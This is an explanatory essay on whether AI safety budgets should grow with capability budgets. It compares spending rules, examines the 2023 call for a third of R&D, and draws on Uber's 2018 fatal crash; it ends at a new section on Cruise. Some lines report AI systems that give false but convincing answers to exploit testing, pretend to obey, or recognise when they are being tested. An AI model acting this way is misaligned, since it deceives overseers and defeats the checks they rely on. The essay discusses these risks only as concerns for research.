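# Should spending on AI safety grow with spending on AI capability? The argument and the self-driving car precedent

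## What it would mean for safety spending to keep up with capability spending

Companies that develop AI devote money, staff time and computing power to making their systems more capable, and usually far less to limiting the harm those systems could do. As development budgets have grown, researchers and some of the companies have debated whether safety budgets should keep up. People sometimes cite self-driving cars as a precedent, arguing that their developers spent more on safety as the cars improved. Whether the precedent is useful depends on what "keep up" means and what counts as safety.

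### Definitions and units

Capability spending is the money, staff time or computing power ("compute") that a developer uses to make an AI system able to do more. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, this mostly means training stronger models and running experiments to find better methods. Safety spending is the money, staff time or compute used to find, measure or reduce the harm a system could do. It covers alignment research (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside the model) and testing. Developers usually measure compute in chip-hours or by what those chip-hours cost.

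A safety share is safety spending as a percentage of some total, and the choice of total matters a good deal. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that puts 50 per cent of its compute into capability research, 5 per cent into safety research and 45 per cent into running models for paying customers. Safety research gets 5 per cent of this laboratory's total compute but 9 per cent of its research compute. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give a sample disclosure for an AI company in which capability research takes 64 per cent of compute, serving customers takes 19 per cent and 7 per cent is idle. Another 4 per cent goes to research with minimal effect on capabilities, which they treat as roughly equivalent to safety research, and 4 per cent to classifiers that detect misuse. This company's safety share could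 be given as 4 per cent (research only, out of all compute), 6 per cent (research only, out of research compute) or 8 per cent (research and classifiers, out of all compute).

Safety's share also depends on the unit used to measure it. Suppose a laboratory spends $60 million on compute and $40 million on staff, and its safety teams have 5 per cent of the compute and 20 per cent of the payroll. Safety then receives $3 million plus $8 million, or 11 per cent of the money, and the laboratory could correctly report any of the three percentages as safety's share.

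Outsiders can seldom do this calculation for a real company. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated the 2025 expenses of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, at about $9.7 billion, but could not separate staff costs from the rest. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, used headcount instead and judged that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), which presents an economic model, measures investment by the number of data points that firms collect for safety training.

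Much of the debate in 2026 uses compute as the measure of spending. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the allocation of compute as one of three things the company wants the public to be able to track. The company's reason, quoted in Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026), is that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 per cent of its research compute during 13–20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That figure is not a share of the company's budget or staff.

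Whatever the unit, safety work is hard to separate from capability work. Larsen and Dean count as capability compute anything with a positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would also rather count harmless work as capabilities than miss capability work, partly because companies under a limit might reframe what they do. They concede that the boundaries are too fuzzy to classify everything correctly. According to *Safetywashing* (2024), research from a safety team or a famous safety researcher is often labelled as safety by default. Estimates of the same laboratory's safety share could therefore differ considerably, depending on how strictly safety work is defined.

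The phrase "safety-capabilities ratio" can add to the confusion because *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) uses it for results rather than spending. The ratio compares how far a piece of research improves safety with how far it improves general capabilities. Work on a model's honesty scores better by this standard than work on its overall accuracy, which scores poorly. A laboratory could do well on this ratio with a very small safety budget.

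### Four rules for how safety spending could grow

People who want safety spending to keep up may have any of four rules in mind: a fixed safety share, one-to-one matching, a rising share, or a limit on risk. These rules would lead to very different budgets for, say, a developer whose capability spending grows from 100 to 1,000 units.

A fixed safety share keeps safety spending at the same percentage of a stated total, such as capability and safety spending combined. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others asked for at least one third of research budgets to go to safety. At one third of the combined total, safety spending rises from 50 to 500 as capability spending rises from 100 to 1,000. One-to-one matching means spending one unit on safety for every unit spent on capability, so safety spending rises from 100 to 1,000. A rising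 share increases as systems become more capable. If it goes from one third to one half over the period, safety spending rises from 50 to 1,000. If a developer keeps safety spending fixed at 50, its safety share falls from 33 per cent to just under 5 per cent.

| Rule | Safety spending when capability spending is 100 | Safety spending when capability spending is 1,000 | Safety share of the two combined |
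|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum (for comparison) | 50 | 50 | Falls from 33% to 5% |
| Fixed share of one third | 50 | 500 | 33% |
| One-to-one matching | 100 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Share rising from one third to one half | 50 | 1,000 | Rises from 33% to 50% |
| Risk target | No set figure | No set figure | No set figure |

Matching capability spending means giving safety half of the total. This requires more safety spending than the one-third rule, but under both rules the safety budget grows tenfold when capability spending does. The same is true of any fixed share, however small. A developer that spends 1 on safety and 100 on capability could move to 10 and 1,000 and truthfully report that safety had kept pace. In Gan's scenario compute doubles every six months, so a laboratory that keeps its safety share at 5 per cent would have twice as much safety compute after six months without changing its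 policy.

Some support for a rising share comes from the economics of growth. Gan describes models by Charles Jones and Leopold Aschenbrenner in which, under certain conditions, a society shifts resources towards safety as it becomes richer. Gan's own model instead weights safety compute towards the early months.

Under a risk target, a developer must spend whatever is needed to keep risk below a set limit. The AI Futures Project, the research group that published Larsen and Dean's proposal, has given the example of a cap of 1 per cent existential risk (the risk of a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover) per company per month. Such a cap does not set a budget. Suppose that tenfold capability spending makes a developer's systems ten times as dangerous before any extra safety work. To hold risk where it was, the developer has to cut it by a factor of ten, which is about 3.3 halvings.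 If each halving costs 50, the safety budget rises from 50 to about 216, well below what the one-third rule requires. If each halving costs 300, the budget rises to about 1,050, which is more than matching requires.

Nobody knows which of these cases is closer to the truth. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) points out that no one has measured how much risk a given amount of safety research removes. A regulator can fix the share of compute and accept whatever risk results, or fix the risk and accept an unknown cost and possibly years of delay.

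### The basic argument

The usual case for spending more on safety as systems improve has four steps, and a demand for proportional spending adds a fifth:

1. More capable systems can do more harm.
2. People use them more widely.
3. They are harder to check.
4. The work of making them safe therefore grows.
5. Spending on that work should grow roughly in proportion to capability spending.

More capable systems *can* do more harm, almost by definition. A model that can find flaws in software can find them for an attacker as well as for a defender. But the claim that more capable systems are more likely to do harm needs evidence. Gan assumes that unintended goals become more likely as models grow stronger, and that stronger models are harder to contain, but the numbers Gan uses come from the AI Futures Project's judgments, not from measurement.

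The premise of wider use is easier to accept. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* forecast a very large increase in deployment as AI came to match human workers on ability and cost. Gan cites a filing in which Anthropic says demand for compute has historically exceeded available capacity.

There is only partial evidence that stronger systems are harder to check. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists several limitations of the company's assessment. Its models might have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes, their relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale, and they might recognise tests more often than the company believes. The report presents these as possibilities and does not show that each generation of models is harder to check than the one before.

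It is less clear whether the total amount of safety work grows. *Safetywashing* argues that some safety problems go away as models improve, while others get worse or appear for the first time. If a safety property closely tracks general capability, a stronger model will probably have more of it without dedicated spending. A developer that accepts this would move its safety budget towards the problems that scale makes worse, and the right size for that budget would depend on how many such problems there are and how hard they turn out to be.

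Even if the work grows, spending may not have to grow in proportion. Gan treats safety knowledge as a stock that continues to protect later, stronger models, so the developer does not have to pay for the same research with every generation. Research can also become cheaper. Gan cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that safety research yields much more now than it did a few years earlier because of the current generation of models. But methods that work on one model may fail on its successor, in which case safety spending might have to rise faster than capability spending. The proportional rule falls between these possibilities, and the basic argument alone gives no reason to choose it.

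The argument often comes with a separate complaint that safety gets too little now. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* estimated that 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were on safety. If that is too low, it is a reason to do more safety work, but it doesn't show that the safety budget should then keep rising with every increase in capability spending.

### Self-driving cars as a precedent

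A self-driving car uses sensors and software to do the work of a human driver. Companies test such cars with a safety driver, who sits in the car, watches the system and takes over when it fails. In driverless operation, the car drives on public roads with no human at the wheel, but only within its operating domain, the roads, speeds, weather and places for which the developer or a regulator has approved it. Approval follows validation, the testing and analysis that shows a finished system behaves safely in use. Validating an autonomous system often takes billions of simulations, according to Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research. Developers may present the results in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. One of the longest-running programmes began at Google in 2009 with about a dozen people and became the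 company Waymo in 2016, Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov said in an interview with the investment firm a16z. Waymo now runs a driverless taxi service in about a dozen US cities, McDowell (2026) reports.

The precedent can be stated as a descriptive claim, that self-driving programmes raised their safety spending as their cars improved, or as a normative one, that AI laboratories should do the same.

The historical claim could mean that safety spending rose in absolute terms or that it rose as a share of total spending. A programme whose whole budget grows tenfold will normally spend more on safety even if its priorities never change. Showing that the share rose would require figures for safety spending and total spending from at least two dates. It would also require a way to classify the work, which may be harder for cars than for chatbots. Software that detects pedestrians more reliably improves both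 the car's driving and its safety, so its cost could be counted as either capability or safety spending.

Even a well-documented history would not establish the normative claim, because the reasons for the spending matter. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) argued that society was unlikely to tolerate deaths caused by machines, so the public would not accept the cars without a guarantee of safety. A company in that position spends on safety to have a product it can sell. An AI laboratory that can sell its models without a comparable guarantee has a different incentive, so the case that it ought to spend more has to rest on the basic argument or something like it.

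Several writers have drawn lessons for AI from self-driving cars, mostly about matters other than budgets. Lee's *What the AI safety movement can learn from the self-driving industry* (2024) opens with a 2016 survey on whether a car should swerve into a wall to avoid a motorcycle, and its subtitle calls for a more specific safety debate. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* treats cars as a warning. Its author, who asked a US Senate committee in 2016 to regulate AI in vehicles, links automotive AI in the United States to at least 25 deaths since then, including deaths involving driver-assistance systems. In the Center for Auto Safety's *Artificial Intelligence and Auto Safety with Phil Koopman*, Koopman suggests that anyone who puts machine learning into a physical machine can learn from the robotaxi companies' experience. Waymo instead stresses how its cars differ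 from other AI, as Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports.

The closest argument to the normative form comes from robotics. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) argues that the conception of safety must scale with what a robot can do, and that developers cannot wait until they have built the robot to invest in safety. This argument is about when to invest and how broadly to define safety, not about a ratio between safety and capability budgets.

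Another possible source is *AI Safety...Ok Doomer*, an August 2024 Google DeepMind podcast episode with Anca Dragan, who leads the lab's work on AI safety and alignment. The published description mentions existential threats and alignment but not cars or budgets, so it offers no basis for crediting the claim to Dragan. The spending claim seems to circulate without figures or a clear author, so it has to be tested against the records of individual self-driving programmes.

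## The 2023 call for a third of AI research budgets

*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development (R&D) budgets on safety. It was published on 24 October 2023, a week before the first international AI Safety Summit. The journal *Science* published a revised version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, on 20 May 2024, a day before the second summit opened in Seoul.

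The first version had 24 authors and the second had 25. Insurance Journal (2023) counted three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and a Nobel laureate among them. Besides Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the group included the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. Most were academics, but some had ties to industry. The *Science* version lists Gillian Hadfield as a policy adviser to OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, and Shai Shalev-Shwartz as chief technology officer of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems.

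The 2023 text does not mention self-driving cars, although Shalev-Shwartz works on them. Its examples of technologies that society governs to reduce risk are pharmaceuticals, financial systems and nuclear energy. These examples support its case for regulation, not its call for a budget share.

### What the third was to cover

Both versions ask companies and public funders to spend the same minimum share on safety and "ethical use", and both describe this share as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". Neither defines ethical use or sets a date for reaching the target. The accompanying list of unsolved research problems is the best guide to what the money was for.

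In October 2023 the list had five entries:

- **Oversight and honesty:** capable systems can exploit weaknesses in testing, for example by producing false but convincing answers.
- **Robustness:** systems behave unpredictably in new situations.
- **Interpretability:** researchers cannot yet explain how large models reach their decisions.
- **Risk evaluation:** developers sometimes discover dangerous abilities only during training or after release.
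- **Emerging challenges:** future systems might, for example, pretend to obey.

A later revision added inclusive AI development, which means reducing bias and considering the values of the people a system affects. The list in *Science* has nine entries, including resilience, or society's ability to withstand harmful uses of AI. The list grew but the share stayed at a third, so a funder could count more kinds of work towards the same target.

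A similar demand came out of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. At least six of the paper's authors attended the meeting of 18–20 October 2023, according to the list of names in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). In the resulting statement, IDAIS (2023) asked leading developers for "a minimum spending commitment of one third" of their AI R&D, and asked governments to fund academic and non-profit research on safety and governance in at least the same proportion. The statement does not mention ethical use, so a company that spent heavily on reducing bias might meet the paper's target but not the IDAIS one.

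### Why the authors wanted more safety research

"Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" argued that AI could outperform people in many critical fields within this decade or the next, and that companies had enough cash to make their largest training runs 100 to 1,000 times bigger. Nobody knew how to align such systems reliably with complex values, and companies in a race might skimp on expensive safety testing. The paper also argued that greater capability alone was unlikely to solve some of the problems it listed, and would make weaknesses in oversight easier to exploit. If that is right, at least some safety work needs dedicated money. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, rejected the urgency and argued that current risks did not call for such measures, VentureBeat reported.

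The *Science* version adds the previous section's estimate that 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications concern safety, which draws on data from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a tracker of research trends. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, an update with data to the end of 2023, found that safety research had grown quickly that year but was still a tiny part of the field.

More recent figures are higher, at least for the leading conferences. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify every paper accepted at three of the main machine-learning conferences, based on its title and abstract. Safety papers made up 0.3 per cent of the total in 2019, 1.5 per cent in 2023 and 8.3 per cent in 2026, though the 2026 figure excludes one conference that had not yet taken place. Some of the growth may come from researchers describing their work differently, which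 would be hard to detect from titles and abstracts alone.

Publication counts are also a poor guide to budgets. If a company published its safety research but kept its best capability research secret, safety's share of its publications would overstate safety's share of its spending. Outsiders still use these counts because they have little other data. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety* (2026), for example, sets out to compare companies by the volume of their publications.

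### Whether a third is "comparable"

If a company divides its whole R&D budget between safety and capability, a third for safety is half of what capability gets, so the two amounts are only loosely comparable. They would be equal if another third went to work that was neither, such as adapting existing models for particular customers. The paper does not specify which division is meant. Because it calls for "at least" a third, a company that split its budget evenly would also comply.

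The choice of total makes a bigger difference. Gan's hypothetical laboratory from the previous section uses 50 per cent of its compute for capability research and 5 per cent for safety research. The paper's target applies to R&D, so the laboratory would have to devote a third of that 55 per cent to safety, or about 18 per cent of its total compute. It could do this by cutting capability research from 50 to about 37 per cent, which would slow that research. To meet the target without cutting capability research, it would have to raise safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its current compute, and its total compute would grow by a fifth.

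Neither version derives the figure. The authors introduce it with "Given the stakes" and do not estimate what the listed problems would cost to solve or how much risk the extra money would remove. Hadfield said that a third "should be the minimum" in *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, the University of Oxford's press release for the *Science* version. The figure is best read as a judgement by well-informed people that safety should become a major part of AI research.

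### Objections and replies

One objection is that the figure of a third is arbitrary, because it has no derivation and the arguments for it would support a quarter or a half just as well. A single figure also doesn't suit every funder. A public agency that mostly pays for AI in weather forecasting has less reason to spend a third on safety than a company building the most powerful general-purpose models.

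Defenders can reply that the exact number matters little while actual spending is so far below it. A laboratory that gives safety 5 per cent of its research budget should increase that share whether the right figure is 15 per cent or 50. This is a good reason to start increasing it, but the laboratory can't use this argument to decide when to stop without the missing measurements of how much risk safety research removes.

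A company could also meet the target by relabelling existing work. "Safety and ethical use" could cover much ordinary product development, since customers also want reliable and unbiased models. ETO had to write its own definition of AI safety research because it found no widely accepted standard. Some people would stretch the category further. In a discussion of *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing*, one participant was surprised that the post did not say more about Anthropic's idea of "keeping safety at the frontier". A company that sees building the strongest models as part of its safety strategy could, on a generous reading, count some capability spending as safety spending.

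The paper's list of problems narrows the category somewhat, and an outside auditor could check a company's accounts against it. But the paper proposes independent scrutiny only for the safety measures that companies commit to take if their models show specified dangerous abilities, not for the budget share. Without such an audit, a binding target of a third would give companies a much stronger motive to relabel work than they have now.

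Funding might also grow faster than the supply of researchers and good projects. *A genealogy of AI safety*, which catalogues 323 events in the field between 2005 and June 2026, reports that funding and research attention rarely align and that one tends to lag the other by years. A laboratory that raised safety's share of its AI research budget from 5 per cent to a third in one year would probably waste some of the money.

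Some evidence, though, suggests that the field could absorb considerably more funding than it gets. The conference data include about 100 safety papers from 2023 and about 1,000 from 2026. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) that a $2 million grant programme for research on AI and mental health had drawn more than 1,000 applications, or less than $2,000 per applicant. The Federation of American Scientists had 3,700 applicants for its policy fellowships (*From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, 2026). The number of applicants doesn't show how well they would do the work, and neither programme hires people to solve the technical problems on the paper's list. Even so, this evidence favours phasing in a higher share over several years more than keeping the current share.

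The most serious objection is that a budget measures effort, not results. A company could spend a third of its R&D money on safety and still release a dangerous model, while a competitor with a smaller but better-run programme released a safe one. The 2023 paper does not rely on the budget share alone, which suggests its authors accepted this objection. It also calls for governments to inspect advanced models before release, hold developers legally liable for foreseeable harm and, if necessary, halt development. The revised text says companies should have to show that their plans keep risks below an acceptable level, which is close to the risk target described in the previous section. Under that scheme, a third of the budget would pay for the research companies need to meet the safety standards, and the standards would determine whether a model is safe enough.

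### From a third to "keeping pace"

No company or government appears to have adopted the one-third target by late 2026. OpenAI had pledged 20 per cent of its compute to one safety programme three months before the paper came out, and Anthropic estimated its safety share at 6 per cent of research compute in July 2026. Most developers have published no figure. CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* reported in 2025 that Hinton wanted companies to devote "like a third" of their computing power to safety research. CBS asked the AI laboratories named in its report for their actual shares, and none gave a number. Hinton's target applied to compute, while the 2023 target applied to R&D budgets, so a company that spends heavily on safety staff but gives them few chips could meet the 2023 target without meeting Hinton's.

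Outsiders are unlikely to be able to check either version. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, AI companies' average score on a transparency index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with major gaps in what they disclosed about compute. The 2026 *AI Safety Index* grades nine companies on 37 indicators. None is named for safety's share of spending, although three of the paper's authors sat on the index's review panel.

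Governments have tended to fund safety in fixed sums. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62* reported that the UK's AI Security Institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. In the United States, the think tank IFP has asked Congress for at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models. These sums do not rise automatically with capability spending. The idea of a required percentage persists mainly in the 2026 proposals for compute floors, which would reserve a minimum share of a company's compute for safety.

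The broadest recent agreement among researchers, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), calls for more public and private money for safety research, but its summary, introduction and conclusion give no figure. The report drew on a meeting in May 2026 and on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The meeting's stated purpose was to drive investment in safety research "so that it keeps pace with capabilities advancement", and the report finds that investment in capabilities continues to outpace safety efforts.

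Many of the same people worked on both documents. Sören Mindermann co-led the 2023 paper, and seven of its other authors sat on the steering committee in Singapore. They may still favour the one-third target. The Singapore report describes itself as a scientific consensus, not a policy document, and it would have been hard to get employees of the companies that would have to pay to agree to a spending target. The report covers general-purpose AI and leaves out self-driving cars as too narrow, so it doesn't support the car precedent either.

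"Keeping pace" is easier to endorse than a fixed third because nobody has settled how to measure it. Casper and Mindermann write that AI research done by AI systems lacks even basic measures, including of whether automated safety work is keeping up with automated capability work. They also doubt that a shortage of research is the main obstacle to managing risk. Researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to mitigate them, but market incentives were not enough to make companies act. A larger research budget would not have prevented those incidents unless companies had also used what researchers already knew.

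## Uber: a self-driving programme without a safety division

Uber, the ride-hailing company, set up its Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) in 2015 to develop self-driving cars. By March 2018 ATG had more than 1,000 staff but no safety division. On the evening of 18 March one of its test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The main evidence on how ATG handled safety is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, produced the report after a 20-month investigation.

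### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 to which ATG had added its own driving software, along with cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). It had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, with one safety driver on board. The road was dry and had street lighting. The NTSB reconstructed the sequence from the car's own data:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
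|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detected Herzberg about 350 feet ahead; the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Lidar picked her up; the software treated her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | The software changed the classification back to vehicle |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | The classification switched several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle, and soon predicted that she would travel along the next lane |
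| 1.5 | 43.8 | She became an unknown object again, now partly in the car's lane; the software planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | The software classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognised an emergency and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | The delay ended; an alarm sounded and the software planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The safety driver took hold of the steering wheel |

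The software predicted an object's movement by combining its past positions with a typical goal for that type of object, such as a car staying in its lane. Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the past positions, and it gave unknown objects no goal. So although Herzberg was walking towards the car's path, the software kept treating her as a new object that was either standing still or moving along the next lane.

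The self-driving system never classified her as a pedestrian. ATG had also not programmed it to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk, although the company trained its safety drivers to watch for jaywalkers and the drivers routinely encountered them. ATG's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

ATG had built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. When hard braking was the only way to prevent a collision, the software waited while it checked the hazard and the safety driver had a chance to take over. It didn't warn the driver when the delay began. The car covered about 60 feet in that second. The software would then brake as hard as ATG allowed only if this could prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow the car gently, even though harder braking might have made the impact less severe.

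The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever ATG's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the car's brake module had no way to prioritise competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Those results are somewhat optimistic, since the simulation assumed perfect sensors and the car was travelling at about the top speed at which the system could respond to pedestrians. But when Thatcham Research, a British research centre, recreated the crash on a test track with a dummy, a standard XC90 also either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

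That left the safety driver to prevent the crash, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. It named her distraction as the probable cause, and listed ATG's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

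### How ATG managed safety

Uber's self-driving unit, ATG, had no corporate safety division and no manager whose only job was to assess the risk of testing on public roads. It expected its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, to do that job as well. ATG also had no formal safety plan and no safety management system, which is an organisation-wide set of procedures for finding, controlling and monitoring risks.

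ATG did spend something on safety, though. NTSB documents quoted by the news site Techyes (2019) mention a "technical system safety team", and a separate NTSB report lists an ATG head of system safety among the investigation's participants. But ATG had no group responsible for operational safety, which covers how people run the tests. Uber replied that its policies and engineering practices, taken together, could be considered a safety plan, but acknowledged that it had no formal one.

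ATG's supervision of its safety drivers was also weak. In Tempe it had 254 drivers and 16 supervisors. Each car had a camera facing the driver, but supervisors told investigators that they rarely reviewed the footage, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Supervisors caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones through these checks between April 2017 and February 2018, and ATG dismissed nine of them. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed footage of the driver in the Tempe crash. She had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode, and ATG had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

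Until the autumn of 2017 each test car carried two people. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, while the other noted unusual events on a laptop for the engineers. ATG then gave the driver a tablet that simplified the note-taking, and removed the second person. ATG told the NTSB that removing the second person allowed it to put more test cars on the road. Some employees had raised safety concerns about the change, according to a New York Times investigation cited by Fortune (2018). Fortune (2019) reported that Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, still used two people.

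In a statement attached to the findings, Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, attributed the change to complacency: the cars were performing as well as expected or better, so ATG decided it didn't need a dedicated observer. Other evidence makes this explanation hard to accept. Jalopnik's *Uber's Autonomous Test Cars Lagged Behind Competitors Before The Arizona Crash*, which also draws on the New York Times investigation, reported that in March 2018 Uber's cars were failing to reach a target of 13 miles between human interventions, so they still needed close watching. Waymo's cars had averaged almost 5,600 miles the year before, though the figures are not strictly comparable because a cautious developer may intervene more often.

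Jalopnik also reported that Uber's new chief executive had considered closing the programme, which may have given its managers a reason to show progress quickly. A few days before the crash, a manager sent senior executives and lawyers an 890-word email about safety problems, according to Corbett (2018), in *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*.

### What Uber was spending

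Uber's spending on the programme was growing quickly. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Uber (2019) reported spending $457 million on research and development for "ATG and Other Technology Programs" in 2018, up from $230 million in 2016 and $384 million in 2017 (Carrier Management, 2019). Self-driving cars alone cost somewhat less, because the total also includes flying cars and other projects (Axios, *Uber committed to self-driving cars, despite setbacks*, 2019).

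The 2017 spending figure is a better guide to conditions before the crash than the 2018 one. ATG kept its self-driving tests off public roads for nine months of 2018 while it reviewed and changed its safety practices, so some of that year's $457 million probably paid for that work. In 2017 spending rose by two-thirds, and that autumn ATG halved the number of people in each test car.

Uber did not disclose how much of the money went to safety, so outsiders cannot calculate a safety share for either year. The number of people per car is a rough substitute, but, as with a budget, it is hard to separate safety from capability. The second person was there mainly to collect information for improving the software, which is capability work. The NTSB still counted that person as a layer of protection, because they might have spotted the hazard and would have reminded the driver to watch the road.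 An accountant could reasonably have recorded the removal of the second person as a saving on data collection rather than a cut to safety.

### What changed after the crash

ATG stopped testing on public roads the next day. Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test in the state a week later, and ATG closed its Tempe operation in May. It resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters, with a speed limit of 25 mph, down from 45.

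By then ATG had changed much of the system. It had removed the one-second delay and let the car brake hard even when braking would only soften an impact. The software now kept an object's past positions when its classification changed, and accounted for people crossing outside crosswalks. ATG also moved its radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on which system's braking commands would take priority, so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. In ATG's simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg.

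ATG put the second person back in the car and installed a camera system that alerted both the driver and a supervisor whenever the driver looked away for several seconds. It cut the maximum time behind the wheel from 10 hours per shift to four. It also created a safety department, independent of the development teams and led by someone with long experience in safety management, and allowed any employee to request a halt to testing. It began building a safety management system, which it expected to finish by 2024.

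Uber sold the programme before finishing that work. According to Uber, the adjusted quarterly loss on ATG and related projects rose from $105 million at the end of 2018 to $130 million a year later. In August 2020 the company promised to publish more safety information about its cars (Laing, 2020, *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*). That December it sold ATG to Aurora, a self-driving company whose chief technology officer had left ATG to co-found it (Fortune, 2020). Uber now backs other companies' systems. It has committed close to $500 million to the start-up Nuro, according to S&P Global's *Uber commits nearly $500 million to Nuro in robo-taxi partnership with Lucid*, slightly more than it spent on ATG and its other technology projects in 2018.

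Uber's experience is evidence against the idea that safety spending rises automatically as capability spending grows. ATG's budget grew quickly while nobody there worked full time on the risks of road testing, and most of the known safety improvements came after Herzberg's death. Safety effort did eventually rise, which partly fits the precedent, but a fatal crash prompted it rather than an improvement in the cars. Before the crash, Uber faced little outside pressure to do more. Arizona didn't require companies to apply for permission to test, and federal safety reports were voluntary. Only 16 developers had submitted one by the time the NTSB finished its investigation, although 62 held permits to test in California.

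### Was the problem money or management?

One could object that this was a failure of management and had little to do with the budget. Many of the missing protections were cheap. The cameras were already in the cars and the phone ban existed, so ATG mainly needed someone to watch the footage. Volvo's emergency braking came with the car. Even the second person in each car would have been affordable. If each safety driver cost ATG $80,000 a year, hiring another 254 in Tempe would have cost about $20 million, roughly 5 per cent of the 2017 budget for ATG and the other projects. A safety department of ten people at $300,000 each would have added less than 1 per cent.

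These sums leave out the cost of slower development. With two people in every car, ATG would have had to hire more staff or run fewer cars. Fixing the radar conflict took engineers' time. ATG reported that removing the braking delay had caused no increase in false alarms, but its cars were then driving at no more than 25 mph. A company behind its competitors may find such delays, which would not appear in a safety budget, harder to accept than the wages of a safety department.

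On balance, the management explanation fits the evidence better. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, blamed an organisation that "did not make safety the top priority", according to Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber’s 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019). More money would have helped only if ATG had spent it on the right things. ATG could have met a target of spending one third of its budget on safety by funding useful research on pedestrian detection, and still had nobody checking whether its drivers were watching the road. The NTSB recommended that federal regulators require and evaluate safety reports from every company testing on public roads, and that ATG finish building its safety management system, but it did not ask for a minimum safety budget.

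## Cruise: rapid expansion, the October 2023 crash and the end of the programme

Cruise, a self-driving company that General Motors (GM) bought in 2016, offered driverless rides to the public in San Francisco for about 20 months. On 2 October 2023 one of its cars hit a pedestrian just after another car had struck her. The Cruise car stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. California suspended Cruise's permits 22 days later, and in December 2024 GM stopped funding the service.

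### Expansion in San Francisco

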